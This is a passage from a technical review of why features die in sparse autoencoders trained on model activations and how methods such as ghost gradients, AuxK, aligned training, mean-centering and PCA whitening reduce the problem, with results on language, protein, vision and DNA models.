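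Skierś and colleagues trained all the SAEs in the diffusion experiment on the same 50,000 gradients, which is very little data. They allowed 32 active features on each gradient, making 1.6 million activations in total, an average of 781 per feature in the narrowest dictionary and 24 in the widest. With more gradients, or gradients for more than one word, the wider dictionaries might have used more of their features.

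### Wide dictionaries with few dead features

Some SAEs have had almost no dead features at high expansion factors. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts, one vector per abstract. Their dictionaries were two to nine times as wide as the embeddings, and every feature activated on at least one abstract.

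In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind. Their dictionaries had 2,048 to 16,384 features for 512-dimensional activations, an expansion factor of 4 to 32. They counted a feature as dead if it had not fired on any of the last 5 million activations. Many features died early in training, but most came back. Recovery took much longer when few features could be active at once, especially in wide dictionaries, and some of the sparsest SAEs never recovered fully.

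Both teams trained with a version of AuxK, an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a gradient. O'Neill and colleagues also centred their embeddings on zero, which removes another cause of dead features. The results therefore show that features in a wide dictionary can stay alive with these measures, but not how many would have survived without them. The slow recovery of the wide and sparse GraphCast SAEs suggests that width still made the problem harder.

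Features also die in narrow dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that about 20% of features were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. That width is less than twice the activation dimension of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models used. Barez and colleagues put the dead share in poorly tuned SAEs at up to 10–50%. Greater width seems to make features more likely to die, but the training method can matter more.

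### Why a dead feature gets no gradient

The gradient of a weight measures how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and write e = x − x̂ for its error on one token. Feature i has encoder row wᵢ, offset bᵢ, decoder direction dᵢ and value zᵢ. The gradients for its weights are

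for dᵢ: −2 zᵢ e

for wᵢ: gᵢ (λ − 2 e·dᵢ) (x − b_pre)

for bᵢ: gᵢ (λ − 2 e·dᵢ)

where gᵢ is 1 if the feature's score is above zero and 0 otherwise. On a token where the feature is inactive, both zᵢ and gᵢ are zero, so all three gradients are zero. The optimizer averages gradients over a batch of tokens. If the feature activates on none of them, the average is zero too, and the batch gives no information about how to improve the feature.

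In a TopK SAE, gᵢ is 1 only when the feature's score is among the k largest, so a feature can be dead even though its scores are positive. In the earlier example with four features and k = 1, the error left by feature 3 is exactly 0.4 times the direction of feature 4, whose score was also 0.4. Features 3 and 4 together would therefore reconstruct the activation perfectly. But feature 4 never activates, so its gradient is zero and provides no training signal that using it would reduce the error. Raising k to 2 would not help, because feature 2 would be selected instead of feature 4.

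A dead feature can become active again in only a few ways. The language model's activations stay the same because the model does not change while the SAE trains. In a ReLU SAE, a dead feature's scores can then change only through the offset b_pre, which all features share. In a TopK SAE, the feature can also become active again if the scores of competing features fall.

### How training kills features

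The formula for the encoder row shows how an L1 penalty can kill a feature. When the feature activates on a token, training raises its score there if 2 e·dᵢ is larger than λ, and lowers it otherwise. The product e·dᵢ is large when the decoder direction points along the part of the activation that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. Early in training, many decoder directions are nearly random, so this product is close to zero and the penalty lowers the feature's scores until it no longer activates on anything, possibly before it has learned a useful direction.

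Nanda's first few SAEs failed because too strong a penalty left almost all their features dead. A common precaution is to start λ at zero and raise it gradually. In a training guide on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for interpretability research, λ rises over the first 5% of training.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it keeps only the k most active features for each input. Barez and colleagues note that once some features have learned the common patterns, the rest have difficulty improving the reconstruction. This may be why the GraphCast SAEs with the smallest k had the most trouble recovering.

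A high learning rate also raises the risk that features die. A large step can push all of a feature's scores below zero, which stops its gradients, so nothing corrects the mistake. A step that makes the scores too high does get corrected, because the feature activates too often and its gradients bring it back down. The direct evidence is anecdotal: Gao and colleagues noticed that the number of dead features fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training. They also found that the largest usable rate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of features. An SAE 16 times as wide can therefore tolerate only a quarter of the rate, so a learning rate copied from a narrow SAE may be too high.

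The optimizer can keep moving a feature after its gradients become zero. Most SAE researchers use Adam, which updates weights using a running average of recent gradients. With the settings of Gao and colleagues, each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest gradient. Adam divides this by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients, which changes 100 times more slowly. If a feature's scores have been falling and it stops activating, its new gradients are zero, but the first average shrinks by only about 10% per step, so the weights keep moving in the same direction. In total they move about as far as they would in nine more ordinary steps, which can leave the feature well below the point where it could activate.

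Adam also makes rare features unstable. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens goes about 2,400 steps without a gradient, and by then the average of its squared gradients has shrunk by about 90%. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so the feature's next step is about three times the learning rate. Momentum then keeps moving the feature over the following steps, for a total of about 30 times the learning rate. A single untypical token can therefore move a rare feature far in the wrong direction. These figures follow from Adam's formula, which shows that leftover momentum can kill a feature but not how often it does. SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, avoids this drift by not updating inactive features.

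The activations themselves can also kill features, either because their average is far from zero or because they vary in only a few directions.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for features that had not activated for many training steps and gave them new encoder weights, chosen to match data points that the SAE was reconstructing badly. A reset feature then activates on tokens with a large error, so it gets a gradient and can learn to reduce that error. The researchers found that this resampling gave better results because more of the dictionary came into use.

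Nanda used a simpler version that gave reset features new random weights, which were no more likely to produce a useful direction than the first set. He suspected that this might explain why the cluster of nearly dead features was so much larger than in the original work.

Resampling works well in some fairly large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues reset dead features four times while training their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, and ended with about as few dead features as their TopK SAEs had, or fewer. But a feature that dies after the last reset stays dead, and resampling did not prevent high death rates in Anthropic's largest SAEs at the time.

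### Ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients in Anthropic's notes as a replacement for resampling. The idea is to give dead features a gradient at every step instead of resetting them now and then. The method adds a second loss, which the SAE computes as follows:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error e.
2. Run it again using only the dead features, here those that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
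3. Scale the resulting output to half the length of e.
4. Compute the squared difference between e and the scaled output.
5. Scale this loss to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the total.

The exponential is always positive and rising, so even a feature with a very negative score gets a gradient. A score of −10 gives a value of only about 0.00005, but the scaling in step 3 compensates for this. Because the scaled output is shorter than the error, the loss tends to fall when the dead features' scores rise. Their decoder directions also turn towards the error left by the alive features.

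SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, and often none. They performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of alive features. Ghost gradients roughly double training compute, but Jermyn and Templeton argued that this was often worthwhile when more than half of a large dictionary would otherwise be dead.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) credits ghost gradients, along with other advice, for a large cut in training time. An SAE with 50,000 features had taken 20 hours to train on a billion tokens. After the changes, one with 25,000 features took 3 hours on 300 million tokens and scored about as well. Using half the features and 30% of the tokens would by itself reduce 20 hours to 3, so any benefit from the new methods was that a smaller run could reach similar quality.

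The case for ghost gradients soon weakened. In a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Tom Conerly reported a bug that made the training code treat every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit may have come from giving all features an extra gradient early on. Conerly also wrote that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

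The training guide on the Transformer Circuits Thread then dropped both resampling and ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of features were dead without them. The guide's method raises λ gradually and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training. Templeton and colleagues say they used this method on Sonnet, where 2% of features were dead with a dictionary of 1 million features, but 65% were dead with 34 million. A method that seems to prevent dead features at one width may therefore fail at a larger one.

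### Transpose initialization and AuxK

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They credit most of the reduction in dead features to two changes. The first is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, up to a scaling factor, so that each feature's encoder row starts out pointing the same way as its decoder direction. These directions can then diverge during training.

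With unrelated random directions, a new feature detects one direction and writes another. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so activating the feature mostly adds error. If the directions match, the feature activates on activations that contain some of its own direction. Adding a value z of a direction d with length one changes the squared error on x from ‖x‖² to

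‖x‖² − 2z (x·d) + z²

which is an improvement whenever z is positive and less than twice x·d. A feature can therefore be useful from the first step, at least until the contributions of several active features overlap. In a test on GPT-2 small with about 131,000 features, this starting point also substantially reduced the final reconstruction error.

The second change is the AuxK loss. During training, Gao and colleagues flag features that have not activated for 10 million tokens. For each token, they select the flagged features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use these to reconstruct the error e. If the result is ê, the total loss becomes

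L + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually set to 1/32. The selected features now get gradients as if they were active. The ordinary reconstruction stays the same, because ê enters only the auxiliary loss. Like ghost gradients, AuxK trains dead features on what the alive ones have missed. But it reuses the scores that the encoder has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

AuxK does not guarantee that a dead feature will revive. In the four-feature example, feature 4's contribution equals the error, so the auxiliary loss is zero and gives no gradient. Feature 4 stays inactive because it still scores below feature 3, which takes the only place in the top k. To revive, a feature must fit the error and also score in the top k on some tokens. This should be harder when k is small, which is consistent with the slow recovery of the sparsest GraphCast SAEs.

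With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in the SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. That leaves about 15.6 million alive, more than in the Sonnet SAE of twice the width, although the two SAEs were trained on different models. The drop from 90% to 7% is only a rough measure of the effect, because the tests that compared countermeasures used 2 million features on GPT-2 small, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many features would have died in the larger SAE without the two changes.

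### Aligned training

Transpose initialization matches each feature's encoder and decoder only at the start of training, while Brzozowski and Chung constrain them throughout. They call the dot product of a feature's encoder row and decoder direction its alignment score. In existing SAEs for three language models, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. The dot products in *Towards Monosemanticity* followed a similar pattern, spread around zero for the cluster of nearly dead features and close to 1 for frequently active features.

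There is a simple reason to expect a score of 1. Suppose a single feature without offsets reconstructs x perfectly. Then x = z d and z = w·x, where w is its encoder row and d its decoder direction. Substituting the first equation into the second gives z = z (w·d), so w·d must be 1. Aligned training enforces this for every feature by computing the encoder row from a freely trainable vector a:

w = a + d (1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²

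For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), then a·d is 0.6 and w is (1.24, 0.32). The dot product of w and d is 1, so adding c times d to an activation now raises the feature's score by c. This means the feature always responds to the direction it writes.

In the ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, aligned training reduced the share of dead features from about 20% to near zero on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. It also reduced the number of dead features in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, and it improved reconstruction in most comparisons. Keeping the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training also reduced the number of dead features, but it made reconstruction worse. Aligned training is less restrictive because the encoder row can still have any component perpendicular to the decoder direction, which can keep a feature from activating in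 response to other features whose directions overlap with its own.

The constraint does not make death impossible, although Brzozowski and Chung describe the method as preventing it structurally. The offset bᵢ remains free, and a sufficiently negative one will keep even a perfectly aligned feature at zero on every token. The feature then gets no gradient, just as in an ordinary SAE. The evidence that the method prevents death is therefore empirical, and comes from two small models and dictionaries of at most 65,536 features. Nobody has yet shown that alignment alone keeps features alive in dictionaries of millions, where the SAEs trained on Sonnet lost most of theirs.

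## Features dead from the start because activations are off-centre

Some features are dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that the same SAE recipe gave almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to activations whose average is far from zero. In such a layer, whether a new feature activates depends mostly on how its random starting direction lines up with that average. Training can revive dead features, but often far too slowly. Subtracting the average beforehand prevents the problem in nearly every model they tried.

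### One recipe, very different death rates

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and DNA, usually with 8,192 features and k = 64. The share of dead features at the middle layers they chose ranged from under 5% to over 95%, and tended to be higher in biology and vision models than in language models.

Death rates varied as much within a single model as between types of model, so model type can't be the whole explanation. In ESM3, a protein model with 48 layers, more than 80% of features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. The SAE settings were the same for every layer, so the cause had to lie in each layer's activations. In layers with many dead features, a few activation coordinates had large values that hardly changed from one token to the next.

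These death rates come from samples of 100,000 examples instead of the usual 10 million, so they may count some rare features as dead. This matters less in a small dictionary. With 64 of 8,192 features active on each example, the average feature activates on one example in 128. The measured rates also levelled off by about 100,000 examples.

### The constant part of a score

An SAE's offsets are zero when training starts, so the score of feature i (its "pre-activation") is the dot product of its encoder row wᵢ with the activation x. If μ is the mean activation, the score has two parts:

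wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every token. The second part, the signal, depends on what the token contains.

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate shifts a feature's score by −10. Encoder rows start with length one, so the other coordinates vary the score with a standard deviation of only about 1, and it stays below zero for every realistic token. A feature with a weight of +0.01 activates on every realistic token. Only features with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate respond to the token's content.

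The mean offset γ measures how strongly shifts dominate signals:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If 100 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, ‖σ‖ is 10, and a mean of length 50 gives γ = 5. It makes no difference whether one coordinate carries the whole offset or several share it.

A large γ can kill a feature in two ways. A feature is dead by ReLU if its score is negative on every token. It is dead by TopK if its score is sometimes positive but never among the k largest, because features with larger shifts fill all k places.

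### Two formulas for the death rate

Both formulas use the fact that, in a space with a large number of dimensions d, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. Across features, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For a typical feature, the signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across tokens, so shifts are γ times as spread out as signals.

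A feature with a negative shift escapes death by ReLU if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one of the N tokens in the sample. The largest of N normally distributed signals is about C standard deviations above zero, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. The feature is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

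P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels out, so γ applies to models of very different sizes. The sample size matters little when γ is large. With 10 million tokens, C rises to 5.2, but the predicted death rate at γ = 15 falls only from 39% to 36%.

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to beat the kth largest score instead of zero. When γ is large, shifts differ so much more than signals that nearly the same k features win on every token. The score needed to win is then roughly constant, at the level that only a fraction k/n of the shifts exceed. This level is t_k standard deviations of the shifts, where

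t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

A feature is dead if its shift falls short of this level by more than its largest signal, which gives

P(dead in a TopK SAE) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the features that are dead by ReLU, since they can't reach the top k either.

The table below shows the formulas' predictions, not measurements, for an untrained SAE with k = 64 and C = 4.26. It omits the TopK values for γ = 1 because the TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3.

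| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead with TopK, 8,192 features | Alive with TopK, 8,192 features | Alive with TopK, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 481 | 811 |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% | 135 | 161 |
| 30 | 44% | 98.9% | 94 | 102 |

At γ = 15, a dictionary eight times as wide starts with only about 26 more live features. There are still only 64 places, so a feature in a wider dictionary needs a higher score to get one. As γ grows without limit, the number alive approaches k, however wide the dictionary is. At γ = 15, the predicted number alive grows more slowly than width to the power 0.1. The exponent is about 0.7 for SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, but the prediction describes an SAE before any training.

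### How well γ predicts real death rates

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations with a single large coordinate, where they could set γ directly. They tried dictionaries 10 to 100 times as wide as the activations and k from 5 to 100, and death rates rose steadily with γ at every combination. The rates depended on the ratio γ in the same way whether they changed the mean or the variation around it.

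Across 454 combinations of a model and a layer, the measured γ and death rate at initialization had a rank correlation of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists have exactly the same order. In AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, γ was about 15 and about 98% of features started out dead, close to the formula's 98.4%.

The correlations depend on rescaling each token's activation to a common size before measuring γ. Without this step, a few tokens with huge activations inflate σ and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation between γ and feature death across layers was −0.61 without rescaling. Rescaling is reasonable because multiplying an activation by a positive number changes neither the order of the scores nor which of them are positive.

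The ReLU formula also assumes that signals are normally distributed. On some layers of ESM3 and another protein model, where γ was between 5 and 15, 5–15% fewer features were dead by ReLU than the formula predicted. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 examples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, which is large enough to activate features with quite negative shifts. These heavy tails were strongest in ESM3's middle layers, so the same γ can leave fewer features dead there than in early or late layers.

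The 454 pairs come from 19 models, and neighbouring layers of the same model are likely to be similar, so the pairs are much weaker evidence than 454 independent tests. Only 87 pairs come from language models, the largest of which has about 410 million parameters.

### Two speeds of recovery

A dead feature can recover only through changes elsewhere in the SAE. Simon and colleagues tracked this recovery on artificial activations with γ = 20. Most of the features that were dead because TopK never selected them revived within about 200,000 training steps. The features that TopK selected on every token first grew to reconstruct the mean. Their values then fell, which allowed other features to reach the top k. Freezing the shared offset b_pre had almost no effect on this recovery.

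Features that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, because only b_pre could raise their scores. The shift disappears as b_pre approaches the mean. Some were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples. With b_pre frozen, they all stayed dead.

As γ increases, b_pre takes much longer to learn the mean. At γ = 5 or less, it covered 99% of the distance within about 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ = 30 or more, where 75–90% of features were still dead.

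Part of the delay arises because the SAE multiplies each encoder weight by the input, so a small change to a weight has a large effect when the input is large, while a change to b_pre is not amplified in this way. The live features therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes much of the error that would have pushed b_pre towards it. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except b_pre at γ = 20, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean within about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

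In real models, b_pre can start very far from the mean activation. After 100,000 steps on AlphaFold3, a late layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layer 30 of ESM3, it had covered less than 0.3% of that distance. Adam moves each coordinate by about one learning rate per step, so even at 0.001, the highest rate Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move a coordinate by only about 100. AlphaFold3's mean activation has a length of about 80,000.

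γ predicts how many features start out dead but not how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have about the same γ, but AlphaFold3's mean activation vector is 160 times as long. After equal training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. The AlphaFold3 figure also depends on the training set-up, since it was 72% in the comparison with GPT-2.

### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

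The AuxK loss applies ReLU to the scores of dead features, so it gives a gradient to features dead by TopK but not to those dead by ReLU. It also didn't noticeably speed up the training of b_pre. Even so, SAEs trained with AuxK at moderate γ had fewer features dead by ReLU.

Simon and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of recovery. When the features that reconstructed the mean lose strength, the score needed to reach the top k falls. This lets some features in, but the same downward pressure pushes others below zero, so they become dead by ReLU. These new deaths offset 29% of the revivals at γ = 14, half at γ = 20, and nearly all at γ = 30 or more. At those highest values, the total number of dead features therefore hardly changed, even though many features switched between dead and alive.

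AuxK helps keep borderline features above zero. It prevented almost all of these new deaths up to γ = 20, but lost its effect beyond about 25, where the fall was too steep. Simon and colleagues add that at high γ most of the features dead by ReLU were dead from the start, which AuxK can't change. But by their formula, the share that starts out dead by ReLU rises only from 42% at γ = 20 to 44% at γ = 30, so the slower learning of b_pre is probably more important.

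The upper limit for AuxK is not sharp. In one experiment with artificial data at γ = 40, AuxK brought the number of dead features close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another at the same γ, with 8,192 features, more than 84% stayed dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest.

Ghost gradients reach features with negative scores but still failed to fix deaths caused by the offset. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential of a very negative score is too small to matter. The method's rescaling step may not help much, because the features with the least negative scores would dominate the combined output and leave little gradient for the rest.

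### Mean-centering

If the offset causes these deaths, removing it should prevent them. Mean-centering removes it by initializing b_pre to the mean activation, μ, instead of zero. Each score is then wᵢ·(x − μ), without the shift, so every feature responds to the token's content from the first training step. This adds no computation at runtime.

Centering reduced the share of dead features at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centering. Centering made little difference on models with a small γ, such as GPT-2. On the DNA model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at initialization after centering, because the model's activations vary in very few directions. PCA whitening solved this separate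 problem.

The choice of centre matters in some models. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean far from the other activations. At layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of features started out dead without centring, 89% with the ordinary mean and none with the geometric median. The two centres were nearly the same in 15 of the 19 models.

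Before this explanation appeared, Bricken and colleagues had already started b_pre at the geometric median in their 2023 experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, after SAEs without such an offset had failed on toy problems. In January 2025, Anthropic described a related method that instead uses a sample of data to set each feature's own offset so that the feature activates on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the dictionary width. This cancels each feature's shift without computing the mean, and the researchers thought it important for avoiding dead features. They also added a small penalty that gives every inactive feature a gradient, including those with negative scores, which get no gradient from AuxK.

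Centering also helped SAEs with other activation functions. With JumpReLU, it reduced dead features from 63% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L. It also left none dead on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but only because the SAEs were much less sparse, with more than 640 features active per input instead of the intended 64.

### Are the revived features any good?

The clearest evidence that centering does more than increase the number of living features comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, had at least one matching feature. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.7.

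| Dictionary width | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Without centering, widening the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 features raised the number of concepts found from 61 to 73. Centering the activations raised it from 61 to 100 in the narrowest dictionary, which had 2,048 features. For an off-centre layer, centering can therefore help far more than widening the dictionary. The test covers one layer of one model, and the researchers used only those concepts, from a list of 833, that features of a related protein model had already matched moderately well.

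On artificial data with γ = 40, they compared the learned features with the true directions. The cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest feature averaged 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. Their standard artificial set-up has 100 true directions in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of 100 features. A dictionary of random directions would average about 0.35 in that set-up, so an uncentred SAE of that size would have learned almost nothing.

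A third test used a separate model to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a feature are to each other. In an ESM3 dictionary of 8,192 features, centering roughly doubled the number of features scoring above 0.5, while the number scoring above zero more than tripled, from about 1,500 to about 5,000. The share of scoring features that passed 0.5 therefore seems to have fallen. Centering produced more good features, but this test doesn't show that the average living feature improved.

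The share of dead features alone is not enough to judge an SAE. Rescaling every ESM3 activation to a common size, without subtracting the mean, reduced that share from about 75% to about 20%, but the resulting SAE found fewer biological concepts than the ordinary one.

### Language models

The off-centre explanation works best for models of proteins and images. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of language models, and ordinary training left no dead features in any model they tried, even though these models also had off-centre activations. At layer 11 of GPT-2, for example, 33% of features were dead at initialization without centering, and none were dead with it.

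Anthropic's 2024 training guide supports the same conclusion. Its SAEs started with all offsets at zero and did not subtract b_pre from the input, so nothing in the SAE could revive a feature whose score was negative on every token. The guide reported fewer than 1% dead features, so by the ReLU formula γ must have been below about 2.2, or below a somewhat higher limit if the signals had heavy tails.

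Some newer language models may be further off-centre. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) examined the largest 0.1% of activation values in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Early in training, those values came mostly from variation between tokens, but late in training the mean accounted for much more of them. This shows that an offset can develop as a language model learns, but it doesn't show that γ becomes large enough to kill many features.

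High death rates in newer language models can have causes other than off-centre activations. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), ordinary SAEs with 16,384 features and no auxiliary loss had 61–83% dead features on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer, and 54–69% on Gemma 2 2B. Scoring features by cosine similarity, which ignores length, reduced the share on Gemma 2 2B to 0.1% or less. This change does not re-centre the activations, so the offset was probably not the main obstacle, although cosine scoring might also help an SAE recover from one. The SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, which left little time for slow recovery. In wider dictionaries trained with the auxiliary loss, at least 99% of features were alive with either scoring method.

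Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for another cause of dead features. They initialised b_pre at the geometric median, yet up to 90% of features still died without other countermeasures. With about 2 million features and k = 32, each feature would activate about 150 times in 10 million tokens if all were equally likely to reach the top k, so few should look dead at the start. Most must therefore have died during training. Simon and colleagues also saw features die during training, on a smaller scale, in a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5. No features were dead at the start, but about 80% died when the L1 penalty was strong enough.

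## Dead features where activations fill few dimensions

Subtracting the average activation does not help if the remaining variation lies along only a few directions. Features that point in those directions then take nearly every place in the top k, and the rest stay dead. This is why subtracting the average did not solve the problem in the DNA model Evo1. SAEs trained on the attention outputs of language models also have high death rates, and attention outputs have fewer effective dimensions than activations at other sites, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. For attention outputs, better starting directions and a different optimizer together cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million features.

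### Effective rank

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use effective rank to measure how many directions a layer's activations really vary in. They collect 10 million activations, subtract the mean and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are proportional to the standard deviations of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives a share:

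p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25, an entropy of ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the activations vary in all four directions.

Simon and colleagues use the same formula with variances instead of standard deviations. Squaring the standard deviations increases the largest share, so the second example would have an effective rank of about 1.003. Their percentages are therefore much lower than those of Wang and colleagues for the same data, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

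### How a few features take every place

Across tokens, the score of a feature with encoder row w has the variance

Σ_j λ_j (w·v_j)²

where λ_j is the variance of the activations along principal component v_j. If all the λ_j are equal, every row of length one has the same score variance, and features compete on equal terms. If a few are much larger than the rest, only features that point partly along those components have scores that vary much.

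In the most extreme case, centred activations vary along a single direction v. Each activation is then some number s times v, and each feature's score is s(w·v). The k features with the largest w·v are selected when s is positive, and the k with the most negative w·v are selected when s is negative. At most 2k features can therefore activate, so the limit for k = 64 is 128 features, whether the dictionary has 8,192 or 8 million.

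Features compete more evenly when activations vary across more dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly over 4 of 4,096 dimensions, the variance of a random feature's score would typically differ from the average across features by about 70%. If it were spread evenly over 2,500 dimensions, the difference would be about 2%.

### Evo1 and the first layers of other models

Evo1 comes close to the extreme case, with 4 of 4,096 principal components holding 99% of the variance at the layer Simon and colleagues studied. Mean-centering reduced the share of features dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Before training, the scores of the live features had a median variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

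Whether a feature died depended on when its score peaked as well as how much it varied. If a feature's score follows the same signal as a stronger feature's but with smaller swings, it peaks on the same tokens and never outranks the stronger feature. A feature with even smaller swings can survive if it peaks when the dominant features are weak.

Several other models have a milder version of the problem, mostly in their first layers. The table gives death rates before training at each model's worst layer, with effective rank calculated from variances.

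| Model | Layer | Effective rank as a share of dimensions | Dead without centering | Dead with centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 (DNA) | 14 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 1 | 0.12% | 75% | 24% |
| ESM2-3B (protein) | 1 | 1.2% | 98% | 26% |
| DINOv2-L (vision) | 1 | 1.3% | 56% | 2% |
| ESM3 (protein) | 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% |
| ProGen2-base (protein) | 1 | 1.4% | 60% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (images) | 4 | 1.8% | 61% | 0% |
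| AlphaFold3 (molecules) | Pairformer | 8.1% | 99% | 1% |
| GPT-2 (language) | 11 | 46% | 33% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues suggest that centering is not enough to prevent dead features when the activations' effective rank is below about 2% of their dimensions. DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are both below that threshold, yet almost none of their features were dead after centering. A very low effective rank is a reason to check for dead features, but does not guarantee them. The middle layers of the affected protein and vision models did not have this problem, so an SAE recipe that works in the middle of a model may fail near its input.

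### PCA whitening

PCA whitening removes the imbalance from the data. It rotates the centred activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, so every random feature has the same score variance. Whitening left no features dead at initialization in any of the 19 models.

Simon and colleagues also whitened Evo1's activations to varying degrees by replacing each component's variance λ with λ^(1−α). At α = 0 the data are only centred, and at α = 1 they are fully whitened. As α rose, the share of dead features fell steadily from 73% to zero at about α = 0.6. At that point, components whose variances originally differed by a factor of 10,000 would still differ by a factor of 40, so eliminating dead features does not require equal variances. The experiment changed only how the variance was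 distributed, which is strong evidence that concentrated variance caused the dead features.

Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation, without rotating first, reduced the share of dead features only to 49%. The coordinates are correlated, so a few directions that combine many of them still hold most of the variance.

Whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. After whitening, a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance counts just as much in the squared error. This helps if the low-variance directions carry concepts, but it wastes features if they carry noise. Simon and colleagues cite a study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved feature quality on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs.

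### Attention outputs use fewer dimensions

Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of activations in several language models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. In most of them, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. "Attention output" here means the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream, after the final linear map. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs read the heads' joined outputs before that map, so the attention result may not apply to them.

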